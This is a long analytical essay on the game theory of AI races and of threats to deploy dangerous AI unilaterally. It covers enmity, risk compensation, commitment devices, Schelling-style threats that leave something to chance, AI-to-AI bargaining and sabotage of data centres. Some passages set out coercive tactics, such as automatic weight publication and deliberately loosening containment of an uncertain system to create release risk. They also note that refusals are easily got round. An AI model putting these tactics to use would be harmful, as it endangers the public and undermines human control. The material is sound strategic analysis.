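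Both states learn at a pace that depends partly on luck, so the one that is behind may catch up. A state that masters the technology completely can deploy it without risk, but its rival may win before it gets there. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1 to both. Enmity, *e*, is less than 1, so even very hostile states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified case shows when a laggard cuts corners. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, and the best AI it can deploy now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If that AI also has a 10% chance of winning, the laggard deploys it only when enmity is above 0.5. If the chance of winning is 40%, enmity above 0.2 is enough. The laggard therefore holds back if it has almost no chance of winning or can tolerate its rival's victory.

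Such a laggard becomes safer if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better and has a fair chance of winning without a gamble. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can therefore carry less risk than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, a close race is riskier, because the laggard would deploy a risky version only if it caught up.

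The capable laggard gains from acting alone because it will lose if it waits. If it threatened to deploy, the leader could weaken the laggard's motive by slowing down to let it catch up, or by making defeat less frightening. Extra safety work on the leader's own system would help less, because the laggard mainly fears that the leader will win, even if it does so safely.

A leader that threatens a capable laggard faces a different problem. It wants the laggard to spend more on safety, but by announcing that it may soon deploy, it also warns the laggard that time is running out. The laggard may respond by taking more risks, which would be consistent with the finding in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

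### When safety work brings deployment forward

People sometimes respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly. Stafford and colleagues find that this effect, called *risk compensation*, can weaken or reverse the benefits of safety research when states are holding back from the riskiest versions of a technology.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a state is choosing between a modest version of its system and a powerful one. The modest version has a 30% chance of winning and a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The powerful one has a 50% chance of winning and a 25% chance of causing a disaster. If neither happens, the rival wins. The modest version is worth −0.36 to the state and the powerful one −0.375, so the state deploys the modest one. Now safety researchers reduce the powerful version's chance of disaster to 20%. The powerful version is now worth −0.35, so the state switches to it,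 and the risk of disaster for everyone rises from 2% to 20%.

A target that had funded this research in response to a threat would have made its own position much worse. It would have ended up safer than it started only if it had funded far more progress, enough to bring the powerful version's risk below 2%.

Enmity changes the result. At an enmity level of 0.6, the state would deploy the powerful version even with a 25% chance of disaster, so the same research would reduce the risk from 25% to 20%. Partial progress on safety is therefore more useful when a state is already reckless than when it is hesitating. This is a problem for a threatener, because the money might lead a developer that has visibly held back its strongest system to deploy it.

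In Gan's model, racing labs speed up when they are forced to spend more on safety, and also when their safety research becomes more productive. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the labs would raise the share of computing power they use for capability from 50% to 61%, which would cancel about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

Faster safety progress can also make it easier for firms to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms and a rising safety threshold, firms that stay level with the threshold give up less growth when it rises quickly, so they gain less by racing ahead. But racing can still be self-sustaining even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms could.

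The two results differ because of when the safety improvements become available. In the example of the two versions, the state can apply the improvement immediately, which makes deploying today more attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety keeps improving, and a firm benefits from later improvements only if it waits for them before moving ahead. A target would therefore gain more by funding a continuing research programme than by handing over a finished method, if the threatener expects the programme to continue and thinks its results are worth waiting for.

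### Why shared ruin may not restrain anyone

One might expect a large enough catastrophe to deter everybody from deploying early. Tan argues that it does not, because the catastrophe harms the state that waits as much as the state that deploys. If both states' systems are equally likely to be safe, the payoffs are

first to deploy: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

the other state: −(1 − *p*)*D*

Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 10, the chance of safety is 60%, and each state loses 200 in a catastrophe. The first state to deploy has an expected payoff of −30, and the other has −80. Going first loses on average, but it is still 50 better than letting the rival go first. If the loss from catastrophe is ten times as large, the payoffs become −750 and −800, and the difference is still 50 because both payoffs fall by the same amount.

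With these numbers, a state prefers going first to going second whenever the prize exceeds about 17, but it expects to gain only if the prize exceeds 150. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where states deploy although they expect to lose. When the loss from catastrophe is 2,000, the region extends to a prize of 1,350. Greater danger widens the region without making either state more willing to wait.

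Nuclear deterrence works differently in his account because a state that waits avoids the war and survives. Striking first provokes retaliation if it fails to destroy the enemy's weapons. The payoff from waiting is about zero instead of −80, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

Tan finds no equivalent of that second strike in the AGI race. If the first system works, its owner dominates every field and the loser has no means of retaliating. If it fails, both sides are already ruined, so retaliation would do no further harm. A target that wanted to deter deployment would have to act beforehand or find a penalty that fell only on the deployer. Tan proposes that developers post a large sum in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification.

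He assumes that if one state waits, the other immediately deploys a system that is just as likely to fail. Yet in his model, the chance of safety rises with the time spent on research. Suppose the rival would use another year to raise that chance from 60% to 90%. In the first example, waiting would then be worth −20, compared with −30 for going first. With the worse catastrophe, waiting would be worth −200, compared with −750. The size of the catastrophe no longer cancels out, and the greater it is, the stronger the case for letting a patient rival go first. So even in the suicide region, a target can reduce the threatener's gain if it can convince the threatener that it will do more research before deploying.

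In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, too, once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race for something they expect to harm them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. A threatener in this position would gladly stop if everyone else did.

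*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches that conclusion directly. In its model, developing the technology further raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends all firms' profits. As long as profits grow proportionally faster than the risk per unit of time, a firm keeps developing it whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

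Fudenberg and Koh find that the race would end at a definite point if firms could immediately see each other stop. If firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a long enough delay, neither may ever stop. When detection is faster but still imperfect, each firm prefers to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. A threatener that demands restraint may therefore keep going for a while after the target has complied.

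### How much of the gain is the prize?

For companies, the race models point towards the case in which the prize dominates. In Gan's main scenario, a racing lab would demand a certain reduction in hazard before accepting another month of delay, and about nine tenths of that reduction is due to the odds of winning it would give up by waiting. This figure is partly an assumption, because Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever value made the labs spend half their computing power on capability research. But it does show how strong the pull of the prize must be for labs to race that hard while facing that much danger.

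His model can also be used to test what a rival's restraint can achieve. Suppose one of the three labs cuts its capability research from 50% of its computing power to almost nothing, and the other two respond in whatever way is best for them.

| Restrained lab's capability research | Response of each other lab | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% |
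| 5% | 44% | 65% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% |

The other labs do slow down, as they would in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but even if the target abandons the race, they cut their research by less than a third, partly because they are still competing with each other. A small concession might even make them speed up. This happens if all three labs start level and the prize is worth less than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins.

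A threatener attracted by the prize responds more to a change in the prize. Bova and colleagues study a *windfall clause*, under which developers promise to give away much of any enormous AI profits. If developers valued those donations as highly as their own profits, promising to give away half would have the same effect on their choices as halving enmity. In the earlier example, the leader's safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. Tan proposes guaranteeing the second state a share of the prize, but in his model the share has to be large. It would have to be about 47% before states waited as long as would be best for both, given a 60% chance of safety, a loss of 200 from catastrophe and a prize of any size.

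States may fit the case of the careless rival better, since a government can fear what an adversary's system would do without expecting much commercial profit from its own. But states also compete for power, and losing that competition to an enemy may seem almost as bad as a disaster. The threat to deploy alone is most promising when the threatener has little to win and believes that its own system is dangerous and the target's is worse. Few leading developers or governments are likely to have so little to win.

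### What each side knows about the other

A target's safety work reduces the threatener's gain only if the threatener knows about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments may find it harder to accept safety measures that slow development if they think other countries are not doing the same. Secret or unconvincing safety work by other countries would not make these governments more willing to accept such measures.

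Information about capabilities has more mixed effects. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which states know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. States compete less if they discover a wide gap, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. Overall, a race is less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly *decisive*, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

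Tan expects a similar reversal as AGI approaches. Reliable monitoring would calm the race while neither side was close to deploying, because a leader could see that it had time for safety work. Near the end, a laggard could see from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and so rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

A believable threat to deploy alone reveals that whoever makes it has a system ready or nearly ready. Rivals far behind may then give up. Those close behind would learn that the contest is tight and little time is left. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that is when states in a decisive race cut safety the most.

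## What makes the threat believable?

If releasing a dangerous system would cause a catastrophe that ruins the developer along with everyone else, the developer may prefer to back down when the target refuses, and the target can work this out. Nuclear powers have the same difficulty. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, points out that no state would deliberately launch a nuclear first strike against an enemy able to retaliate unless its own existence were at stake. Threatening a first strike therefore can't deter every lesser offence.

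In the bluffing version of the earlier two-move game, if B (the target) refuses to invest, A (the threatener) gets 4 by holding its system back and 3 by deploying it. A's threat is therefore believable only if A faces a penalty of more than 1 for backing down. But the penalty must not also make A want to deploy after B has invested, when A gets 6 by holding back and 4 by deploying.

### Making it costly to back down

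Heavy spending on a launch commits A to deploying after a refusal only if deployment would recover the money. Suppose A spends 1.5 on data centres. If the money is gone whatever A does next, A's payoffs after a refusal fall to 2.5 for holding and 1.5 for deploying, so it still holds. If deployment would recover the money, perhaps because the data centres are useless without the new system, A would get 2.5 by holding and 3 by deploying, so it would deploy.

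But the same investment tempts A to deploy even after B complies. With 1.5 at stake, A still prefers to hold, because it gets 4.5 by holding and 4 by deploying. With 2.5 at stake, it would get only 3.5 by holding, so it would deploy anyway and B would have no reason to comply. The investment works only if it is between 1 and 2, and B would find it hard to tell whether A had stayed within that range. Leading developers also build data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, so the spending alone is weak evidence of a threat.

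A public pledge can attach the penalty only to backing down. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Similarly, a developer could sign contracts requiring it to pay customers damages if it delays a release without getting the safety agreement it demanded. A chief executive or head of government could announce a release date and stake their reputation on it.

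Such pledges can fail to bind the person who makes them. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet, though this would be harder if the buyer had bet with many people. Customers who feared a catastrophe might release a developer from its contracts for nothing. A public promise binds only if its audience would punish a retreat, and people who were afraid of the system would more likely be relieved. The developer could also release a weakened version to a few customers and claim it had kept its word. Schelling therefore advises wording a threat to leave as little room for judgement as possible.

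Delegation gives the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling's example is a car insurer, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can because it has to protect its reputation for future claims. A developer might give the right to release its system to a partner company that would earn a lot from the release and bear little of the risk. A government might leave the decision to a military command that fears the rival's system more than its own. However, a government can usually overrule its commanders, and a developer may be able to buy back the partner's rights. A partner eager enough to deploy after a refusal may also be eager to deploy after the target has paid.

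With an automatic trigger, the developer no longer has to decide whether to carry out the threat. A server could publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a fixed date unless it detected a payment from the target. The target would then have what Schelling, borrowing from accident law, calls the "last clear chance" to prevent the harm. But the target could not easily confirm that the developer had no hidden way to switch the server off, and a developer that shared the danger would have a strong reason to keep one. The server could verify a payment more easily than it could verify that a rival was really spending a fifth of its computing power on safety. If it failed to detect compliance, it would publish the weights even though the target had complied.

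Reputation is a slower method. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) observes that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose to become known as hard to subdue. Schelling suggests dividing a threat into small steps, so that carrying out the early ones makes the rest more believable. A developer could lift one restriction on its system for every month without an agreement. This would show that it was willing to take small risks, but not that it would take a catastrophic one. After a catastrophe, it might have no future negotiations where its reputation would help. And a developer known for deploying regardless of what others do would find it harder to persuade a target that paying would affect whether it deploys.

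### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling uses two people in a boat to illustrate a threat that creates a risk of disaster instead of promising a certain one. Someone who would never deliberately sink the boat may still be willing to rock it. He doesn't decide whether it tips over, so the other passenger can't rely on his good sense at the last moment.

Suppose that complying would cost the target 6 and that deployment would cost it 30. If a refusal leads to deployment with probability *p*, refusing costs 30*p* on average. The target does better by complying when

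30*p* > 6, or *p* > 20%

Schelling writes the threshold as 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the extra loss from deployment divided by the cost of complying. Here *X* is (30 − 6)/6 = 4, which again gives 20%. Halving the demand to 3 would halve the threshold to 10%. The risk of disaster may be lower than the risk of deployment. If the cost of 30 represents a one-in-four chance of losing 120, a 20% chance of deployment means a 5% chance of disaster.

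The threatener runs this risk whenever the target refuses. Suppose the threatener gains 5 if the target complies and loses 40 if the system is deployed. Suppose also that one target in four would refuse no matter how high the risk is, perhaps because it has misunderstood the threat or can't pay. The table shows the threatener's average result at different levels of risk.

| Chance of deployment after a refusal | What the other three in four do | Threatener's average result |
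|---|---|---|
| 10% | Refuse | −4 |
| 25% | Comply | +1.25 |
| 50% | Comply | −1.25 |
| 100% | Comply | −6.25 |

The threat is worth making only if the risk is between 20% and 37.5%. A lower risk persuades nobody, and with a higher one the threatener expects to lose more than it gains. Within this range, the threatener does best with the smallest risk that still works. If more than about 38% of targets would refuse regardless, no level of risk would be worthwhile.

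After a refusal, a 25% risk gives the threatener an average loss of 10 and no benefit, so it would call the risk off if it could. Schelling stresses that someone who says he *may* act can still choose, and his opponent will expect him to choose safety. The risk must therefore be partly out of his control. Leaving something to chance reduces the penalty needed to hold the threatener to its word from 40 to 10, but some commitment is still necessary.

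A developer could create this kind of risk by continuing to train and test a system it isn't sure it can contain. It might give the system wider internet access, or give more people access to the weights, so that an error or theft could release the system before anyone decided to deploy it. The danger would begin at once and last until the target complied, as in Schelling's example of a boat that is already rocking.

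If that danger were 2% a week, the target would face a cumulative risk of 18% over ten weeks and 22% over twelve. It would hold out if it expected the developer to give up after ten weeks, and comply if it expected the pressure to last for twelve. But the developer runs the same risk while it waits. If the target needed four weeks to comply, the developer's expected gain would fall from 5 to about 1.5, and at six weeks it would be slightly negative. The developer could still gain by waiting for a signature or a payment, but probably not by waiting for the safety research itself.

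### Why resolve is hard to prove

Fearon argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The same is true when deployment would harm both the threatener and the target. Rational opponents may still fail to settle, and one of his main explanations is that each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them.

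In a simple example, the target faces one of two kinds of developer. A reluctant developer will hold its system back if the target spends 2 on safety, while an eager one will deploy unless the target spends 8. The target would lose 30 if the developer deployed. If the target thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is eager, it can offer 8 and prevent deployment, or offer 2 and lose 4.8 on average (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30). It will offer 2, and one time in ten the developer will deploy, even though the developer would have accepted 8 and the target would rather have spent 8 than lose 30. The target will offer 8 only if the chance of an eager developer exceeds about 21%. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off, in which a more generous offer is more likely to prevent conflict but costs more.

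Asking the developer whether it is eager or reluctant wouldn't help, because a reluctant one would claim to be eager in order to get 8 instead of 2. Fearon proves a similar result in his model, where announcements that don't directly affect either side's payoffs leave both the demands and the risk of war unchanged. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

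A developer could back its threat with proof, but this might reveal how its system works. Japan faced a comparable problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at about even. In Fearon's account, Japan could not have corrected the Russians by explaining its war plan without making the plan less likely to succeed.

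Some actions are convincing because a bluffer would be afraid to take them. Mobilising an army can show resolve, but it also makes war more likely. Similarly, a developer could begin a limited release of its system, which a bluffer would hesitate to do. The target would learn more from that than from any speech, but the developer would already be causing the harm the bargain was meant to prevent.

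### Why the target may not trust the bargain

Even a target that believes the threat may doubt that paying will protect it. In the example where complying costs 6 and deployment costs 30, let *r* be the chance that the threatener deploys after the target has complied. Complying then costs 6 + 30*r*, and refusing costs 30*p*. The target should comply only if

*p* − *r* > 20%

The target's decision depends on how much complying would lower the risk of deployment. Suppose it should comply only if that lowers the risk by more than 20 percentage points. If it expects a 50% chance of deployment after refusing and a 35% chance after complying, it should refuse. The threatener could change this by raising the risk after refusal above 55% or lowering the risk after compliance below 30%. Handing the decision to a partner eager to deploy might raise both risks and so achieve nothing.

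Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states can't credibly make promises they would later have a reason to break. Suppose one state is becoming stronger. Its rival would accept peace on today's terms, but knows that the rising state will be able to demand more later. The rising state can't bind itself not to use its new strength, so the rival may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. This can happen even if both states understand each other's motives perfectly. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems like this one contribute significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

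A target that pays for safety today faces the same difficulty if the developer making the threat is improving its system. A modest system might earn the developer less than the agreement does, but next year's version might earn far more. The developer could then have good reason to change its mind, even if it sincerely intended to wait.

The concession itself may make this worse. In 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland for some small islands to help defend Leningrad. Fearon writes that Finland refused partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and a war followed. Funding safety research that makes a powerful system easier to release is a concession of this kind. A target might more safely fund work that helps monitor both sides' systems.

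Schelling suggests breaking an exchange into small parts, so that neither side has much to lose by trusting the other. The target could pay for each month the developer holds its system back. This works best if each payment changes the developer's position only slightly. It would fail if one month's research made the system safe enough to sell, or if the developer expected the payments to end soon.

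### Options for credible restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, describes two ways that growing power undermines promises. Penalties that seem large now may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. Leaders may also be replaced, or may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. In the paper's model, a rival that trusts the present government will still start a preventive war if the chance of such a change in leadership or intentions is greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being overwhelmed. If those losses are 10 and 100, a chance above 10% is enough.

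According to the paper, sacrifices that a state makes regardless of what it does later are unlikely to make its promise believable. An aggressive state would make them as readily as a restrained one, because it has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive state would expect to gain by breaking it. Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be enough, because voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have no way to punish a state that has become dominant.

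An *escrow* would provide a more tangible penalty. The United States would hand assets to an independent party and lose them if it broke its promise. If it got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break its promise, so the paper suggests placing AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. Americans could still use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. A deposit that politicians would accept might be too small to restrain a much richer country. A powerful state might also take its assets back by force, though the host could destroy them first.

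A developer that promised to withhold a system could use the same arrangement, and it would suit a developer better in one respect. Serving a powerful model to millions of customers takes many chips, so seizing them would hamper the deployment as well as punish it. Seizure would hamper the deployment much less if the developer had published the weights for others to run.

The paper also considers making the forbidden act impossible, which it calls a *foreclosure guarantee*. Hardware might prevent AI systems from having certain dangerous abilities, although the technology could take several years to develop. Developers could train models to refuse to help with an attack, but users often find ways around such refusals, and someone with the weights can easily remove them. Weapons might be built so that they can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to detect an attack reliably, whereas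 a weapon restricted to a certain area needs only to detect its location.

A promise not to deploy might be easier to check if it confined a system to one data centre than if it banned dangerous uses. The target of the threat would notice a public release, but might not notice the developer privately using the system to speed up its own research. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that ruling out secret AI systems could require tracking large amounts of computing power.

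Its more immediate proposals are modest: regular diplomacy, officials with a record of restraint, respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and stronger congressional oversight of first strikes and covert action. No single measure would be enough, but several together might reassure a rival already unsure whether it faced a threat. The measures would not have to be permanent if the rival expected to catch up. Some could backfire, since new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

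A company could make its promise to hold back harder to reverse quickly by writing it into its charter and giving an independent board a veto over release. The veto would have to apply only once the target had complied, because the company's original threat would be weaker if the board could also block deployment after the target refused.

### When AIs bargain and both hurry to commit

AI systems may eventually bargain on behalf of developers or states, and they might be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, dividing a resource such as computing power. Before they bargain, each can commit to a *program*, a procedure that determines what it will demand and what it will do if the talks fail, and that can depend on the other AI's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything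 if she can prove that Bob's would give in. Otherwise, it might accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

Each AI can also delay a full commitment while it thinks or develops better ways to bind itself. It might commit only to certain principles, or hand the decision to a successor trained to follow them. Bargaining begins once each AI knows which program the other has chosen. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. Otherwise, each does what its program specifies for failed bargaining, which may be conflict.

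Schelling illustrates the danger with a society where everybody treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to make a firm demand wins, because the other can only accept it or get nothing. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a demand before the other's arrives, and then neither can give way.

Suppose two AIs are negotiating for rival labs, which must together supply 100 units of safety spending to prevent deployment. If they succeed, each lab gets 100 minus its own contribution. If they fail, both get 0. Before learning what the other has done, each AI can commit to supplying no more than 30 units.

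| | Other lab waits | Other lab commits |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | 50 | 30 |
| Lab commits | 70 | 0 |

An AI does better by committing if it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that the other has already committed. If each commits 40% of the time, the talks fail 16% of the time, and each lab averages 42 instead of the 50 it would get if both waited. If each wrongly assumes it is ahead, both commit and the talks always fail.

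An AI could avoid this problem with a conditional program that commits it to supplying half if the other AI does too, and nothing otherwise. Two AIs with this program would reach an agreement. But if the other AI had already committed to supplying no more than 30, the conditional program would cause the talks to fail. The program protects its owner only if the other AI sees it before making its own commitment, so even AIs that can make flexible commitments may have a reason to commit quickly.

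DiGiovanni notes that an AI might also refuse to receive information about the other AI's commitments. Bob gains nothing by making an extreme demand early if he knows that Alice won't see it before choosing her own program. Refusing is risky because Bob might do the same. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the two will predict each other correctly or settle into an *equilibrium*, in which neither could do better by changing its choice alone. He assumes that their commitments are fully believable and that neither has private information, so his model leaves out bluffing. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of the AIs' human developers.

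A human target may have the same reason as an AI to commit first. A legislature could ban payments to any developer that threatens deployment. If it did so before a threat was made, the developer would have little to gain by making one. If the developer had already committed to carrying out a threat, the ban would make deployment certain. Schelling observes that both sides would then want to undo their commitments but might fail, because each way of doing so would favour one side.

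## What military and economic power does it require?

In Millard-Ball's example, Tuvalu has a strong motive to cool the planet alone. But a larger country that disliked the scheme could destroy the equipment or blockade the islands. The target of a threat to deploy has no reason to make concessions if it can easily stop the deployment.

An actor making this threat needs power as well as a motive. It must be able to deploy AI alone, protect its project from sabotage and attack, and withstand sanctions and the loss of supplies. A company must also be able to resist its own government, and a government must be able to control the companies that build its AI.

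### Who could stop Tuvalu?

Some researchers think no state would geoengineer against the will of the major powers. They believe the usual cost estimates are too low, plausibly by a factor of ten, and that a deployer would need more than money. A scheme big enough to matter would be hard to hide and vulnerable to attack. To keep it running, a country would need territory, international standing and forces strong enough to deter interference, which all but rules out small states and rich individuals. These researchers doubt that even India would launch a scheme that changed China's weather without China's agreement, because the risk of war would be enormous.

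Other researchers still expect unilateral action, because cooling looks cheap and countries want different temperatures. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2019) gives the example of two countries that averaged 16°C and 10°C before industrialisation. If warming adds 3°C to both, and economies grow fastest at about 13°C, the hotter country wants 6°C of cooling and the cooler one wants none. A government with that much to gain might accept a serious risk of retaliation, especially if it were as hard to attack as China or the United States.

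The objection weakens Tuvalu's threat more than a major power's. In the earlier two-move game, the target gets 5 by investing and should refuse if the chance of deployment is below one third. If the target's navy could stop the scheme four times out of five, that chance would be at most one fifth. Refusing would then give the target at least 5.8 on average, minus whatever it loses by using the navy, so it should refuse as long as that loss is below 0.8.

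### When the target can undo the cooling

Heyen and colleagues study a less violent way to stop a deployer. *Counter-geoengineering* would either neutralise the cooling particles or release something that warms the planet. Neither technology exists yet, but the model gives both to two countries that disagree about the best temperature. Each country's loss is

*b*(*P* − *T*)²/2 + *cg*²/2

where *P* is the change in temperature it wants, *T* is the change that both countries' interventions produce together, and *g* is the size of its own intervention. Everyone lives with the same temperature, but each country pays only for what it does itself.

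The countries can first sign one of two treaties. Under a *moratorium*, neither intervenes. Under a *deployment treaty*, they choose the interventions that minimise their combined loss. If they sign neither, each chooses its own intervention before seeing the other's.

Suppose *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, country A wants the planet 2.2°C cooler, and country B wants it 0.2°C warmer. If B cannot counter A's cooling, A cools the planet by about 1.5°C. If B can, A cools by 2.8°C and B warms by 2°C, so both spend heavily for a net cooling of 0.8°C. Heyen and colleagues call this a *climate clash*.

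The table lists each country's loss under their formulas, A's first, for this pair of countries and for two pairs that disagree less. Lower numbers are better.

| | A wants 1.4°C of cooling, B wants 0.6°C | A wants 1.6°C, B wants 0.4°C | A wants 2.2°C, B wants 0.2°C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cools and B cannot counter | 0.65, 0.11 | 0.85, 0.44 | 1.61, 2.78 |
| Climate clash | 1.08, 0.12 | 1.92, 0.48 | 5.88, 3.00 |
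| Moratorium | 1.96, 0.36 | 2.56, 0.16 | 4.84, 0.04 |
| Deployment treaty | 0.36, 0.18 | 0.60, 0.34 | 1.82, 1.28 |

When the countries want 1.4°C and 0.6°C of cooling, they clash. B needs only a little warming to get close to what it wants, and it loses less by clashing than under either treaty. When they want 1.6°C and 0.4°C, B loses enough in a clash to accept the deployment treaty, while A prefers a clash to a moratorium. When they are furthest apart, both prefer either treaty to a clash, but A would choose the deployment treaty and B the moratorium.

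In that last case, A negotiates only because B can counter. A would lose 1.61 by acting unopposed and 1.82 under the deployment treaty, so it would refuse to sign if B could not counter. But if they settled on a moratorium, their combined loss would be 4.88, compared with 4.39 if A acted unopposed. Heyen and colleagues also find that a moratorium can be worse than letting the free driver act unopposed, and that countries may clash even when treaties are available.

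### Three ways to answer a rival's AI

Defensive systems might reduce some of the harm from a released AI model, but nobody can release a second model that cancels the first, so a state that objects has to act before deployment. If it has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, it can acquiesce, negotiate an agreement, or threaten coercion.

A country that acquiesces avoids a fight but lets its rival decide how much safety work is enough and what the AI is for. Weak countries may have no alternative. Great powers seldom accept a threat of this size, but some have. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power.

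An agreement could forbid deployment until both sides had good evidence that the system was safe, and could also specify what the system could be used for. Drug discovery, for example, would cause little argument, but research in fundamental physics would cause more because it might produce a new energy source or a new weapon. Each side would also need to check that the other was complying. They might put a lock on the computers that opens only if both consent, but nobody knows whether such devices would provide enough reassurance.

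Coercion could begin with sanctions, move on to covert operations and end in military strikes. A state can start without anyone's consent. However, sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined rival without stopping it, and each failure creates pressure to try something harsher. An agreement before deployment therefore looks like the least bad option, even though it would be hard to enforce.

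The threatener wants the target to accept an agreement under which it pays for safety work. If the target instead acquiesces to deployment, the threatener can deploy but gets no safety investment. If the target can easily coerce the threatener, the threatener may be unable to deploy.

### The means to deploy

Few organisations can build a leading system. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade, a several-hundredfold increase. Clever design can lower the cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), R1 needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

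The leading AI companies can already deploy on a vast scale, but often on equipment that other firms own. In the early 2020s, three American firms held at least 60% of the world's cloud computing market. A developer that rents computers from one of these firms needs that firm's cooperation to carry out its threat, and the firm may be a rival and so a possible target of the threat.

Most middle powers have less to threaten with. Jones (2026) describes in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* how the Gulf states have put billions of dollars into AI infrastructure and attracted foreign technology companies with land and cheap energy. They can supply the electricity and buildings, but they have to buy the best chips from abroad and usually rely on foreign models too. China and the United States have their own leading developers, so they are the only states that could clearly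 make the threat with a domestic system.

Publishing a model's weights requires far fewer resources than running the model for customers. Anyone who had trained or stolen a dangerous model could put its weights online at almost no cost and leave others to supply the chips needed to run it. A middle power or a small company could therefore threaten publication without being able to run a large service. But publication would bring it little income, so the target would have more reason to suspect a bluff.

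### Protecting the project

Hendrycks and colleagues think that even a superpower would struggle to protect a bid for dominance through AI. In their view, such a project threatens a rival's survival whether or not the developers keep control of their system. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it might let the developers dominate everyone else. The rival would therefore rather disable the project than wait to see which happens. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the expectation of such sabotage to deter the bid.

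Available measures range from espionage and covert interference to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, military strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could attack it during construction or threaten something unrelated to AI.

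Events in the Gulf have confirmed part of this argument. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports significant disruption to financial and other digital services in the region. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that cloud services depend on buildings that drones can hit. Iran is not a leader in AI, but it damaged the property of one of the largest American technology companies. However, the strikes were retaliation for an American and Israeli attack, and there is no sign that they set back the development of a leading model.

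Even so, a threatener doesn't need a project that nobody can damage. Return to the two-move game, where B gets 5 by investing, 7 if it refuses and A doesn't deploy, and 1 if it refuses and A does. Suppose B can refuse and then sabotage A's project, with a chance *q* of success and at a cost of *k*. On average, sabotage brings B

1 + 6*q* − *k*

which is better than investing only if *q* is greater than (4 + *k*)/6. If sabotage costs B 0.5, it must work more than 75% of the time. If the cost is above 2, B should invest even when sabotage is certain to work.

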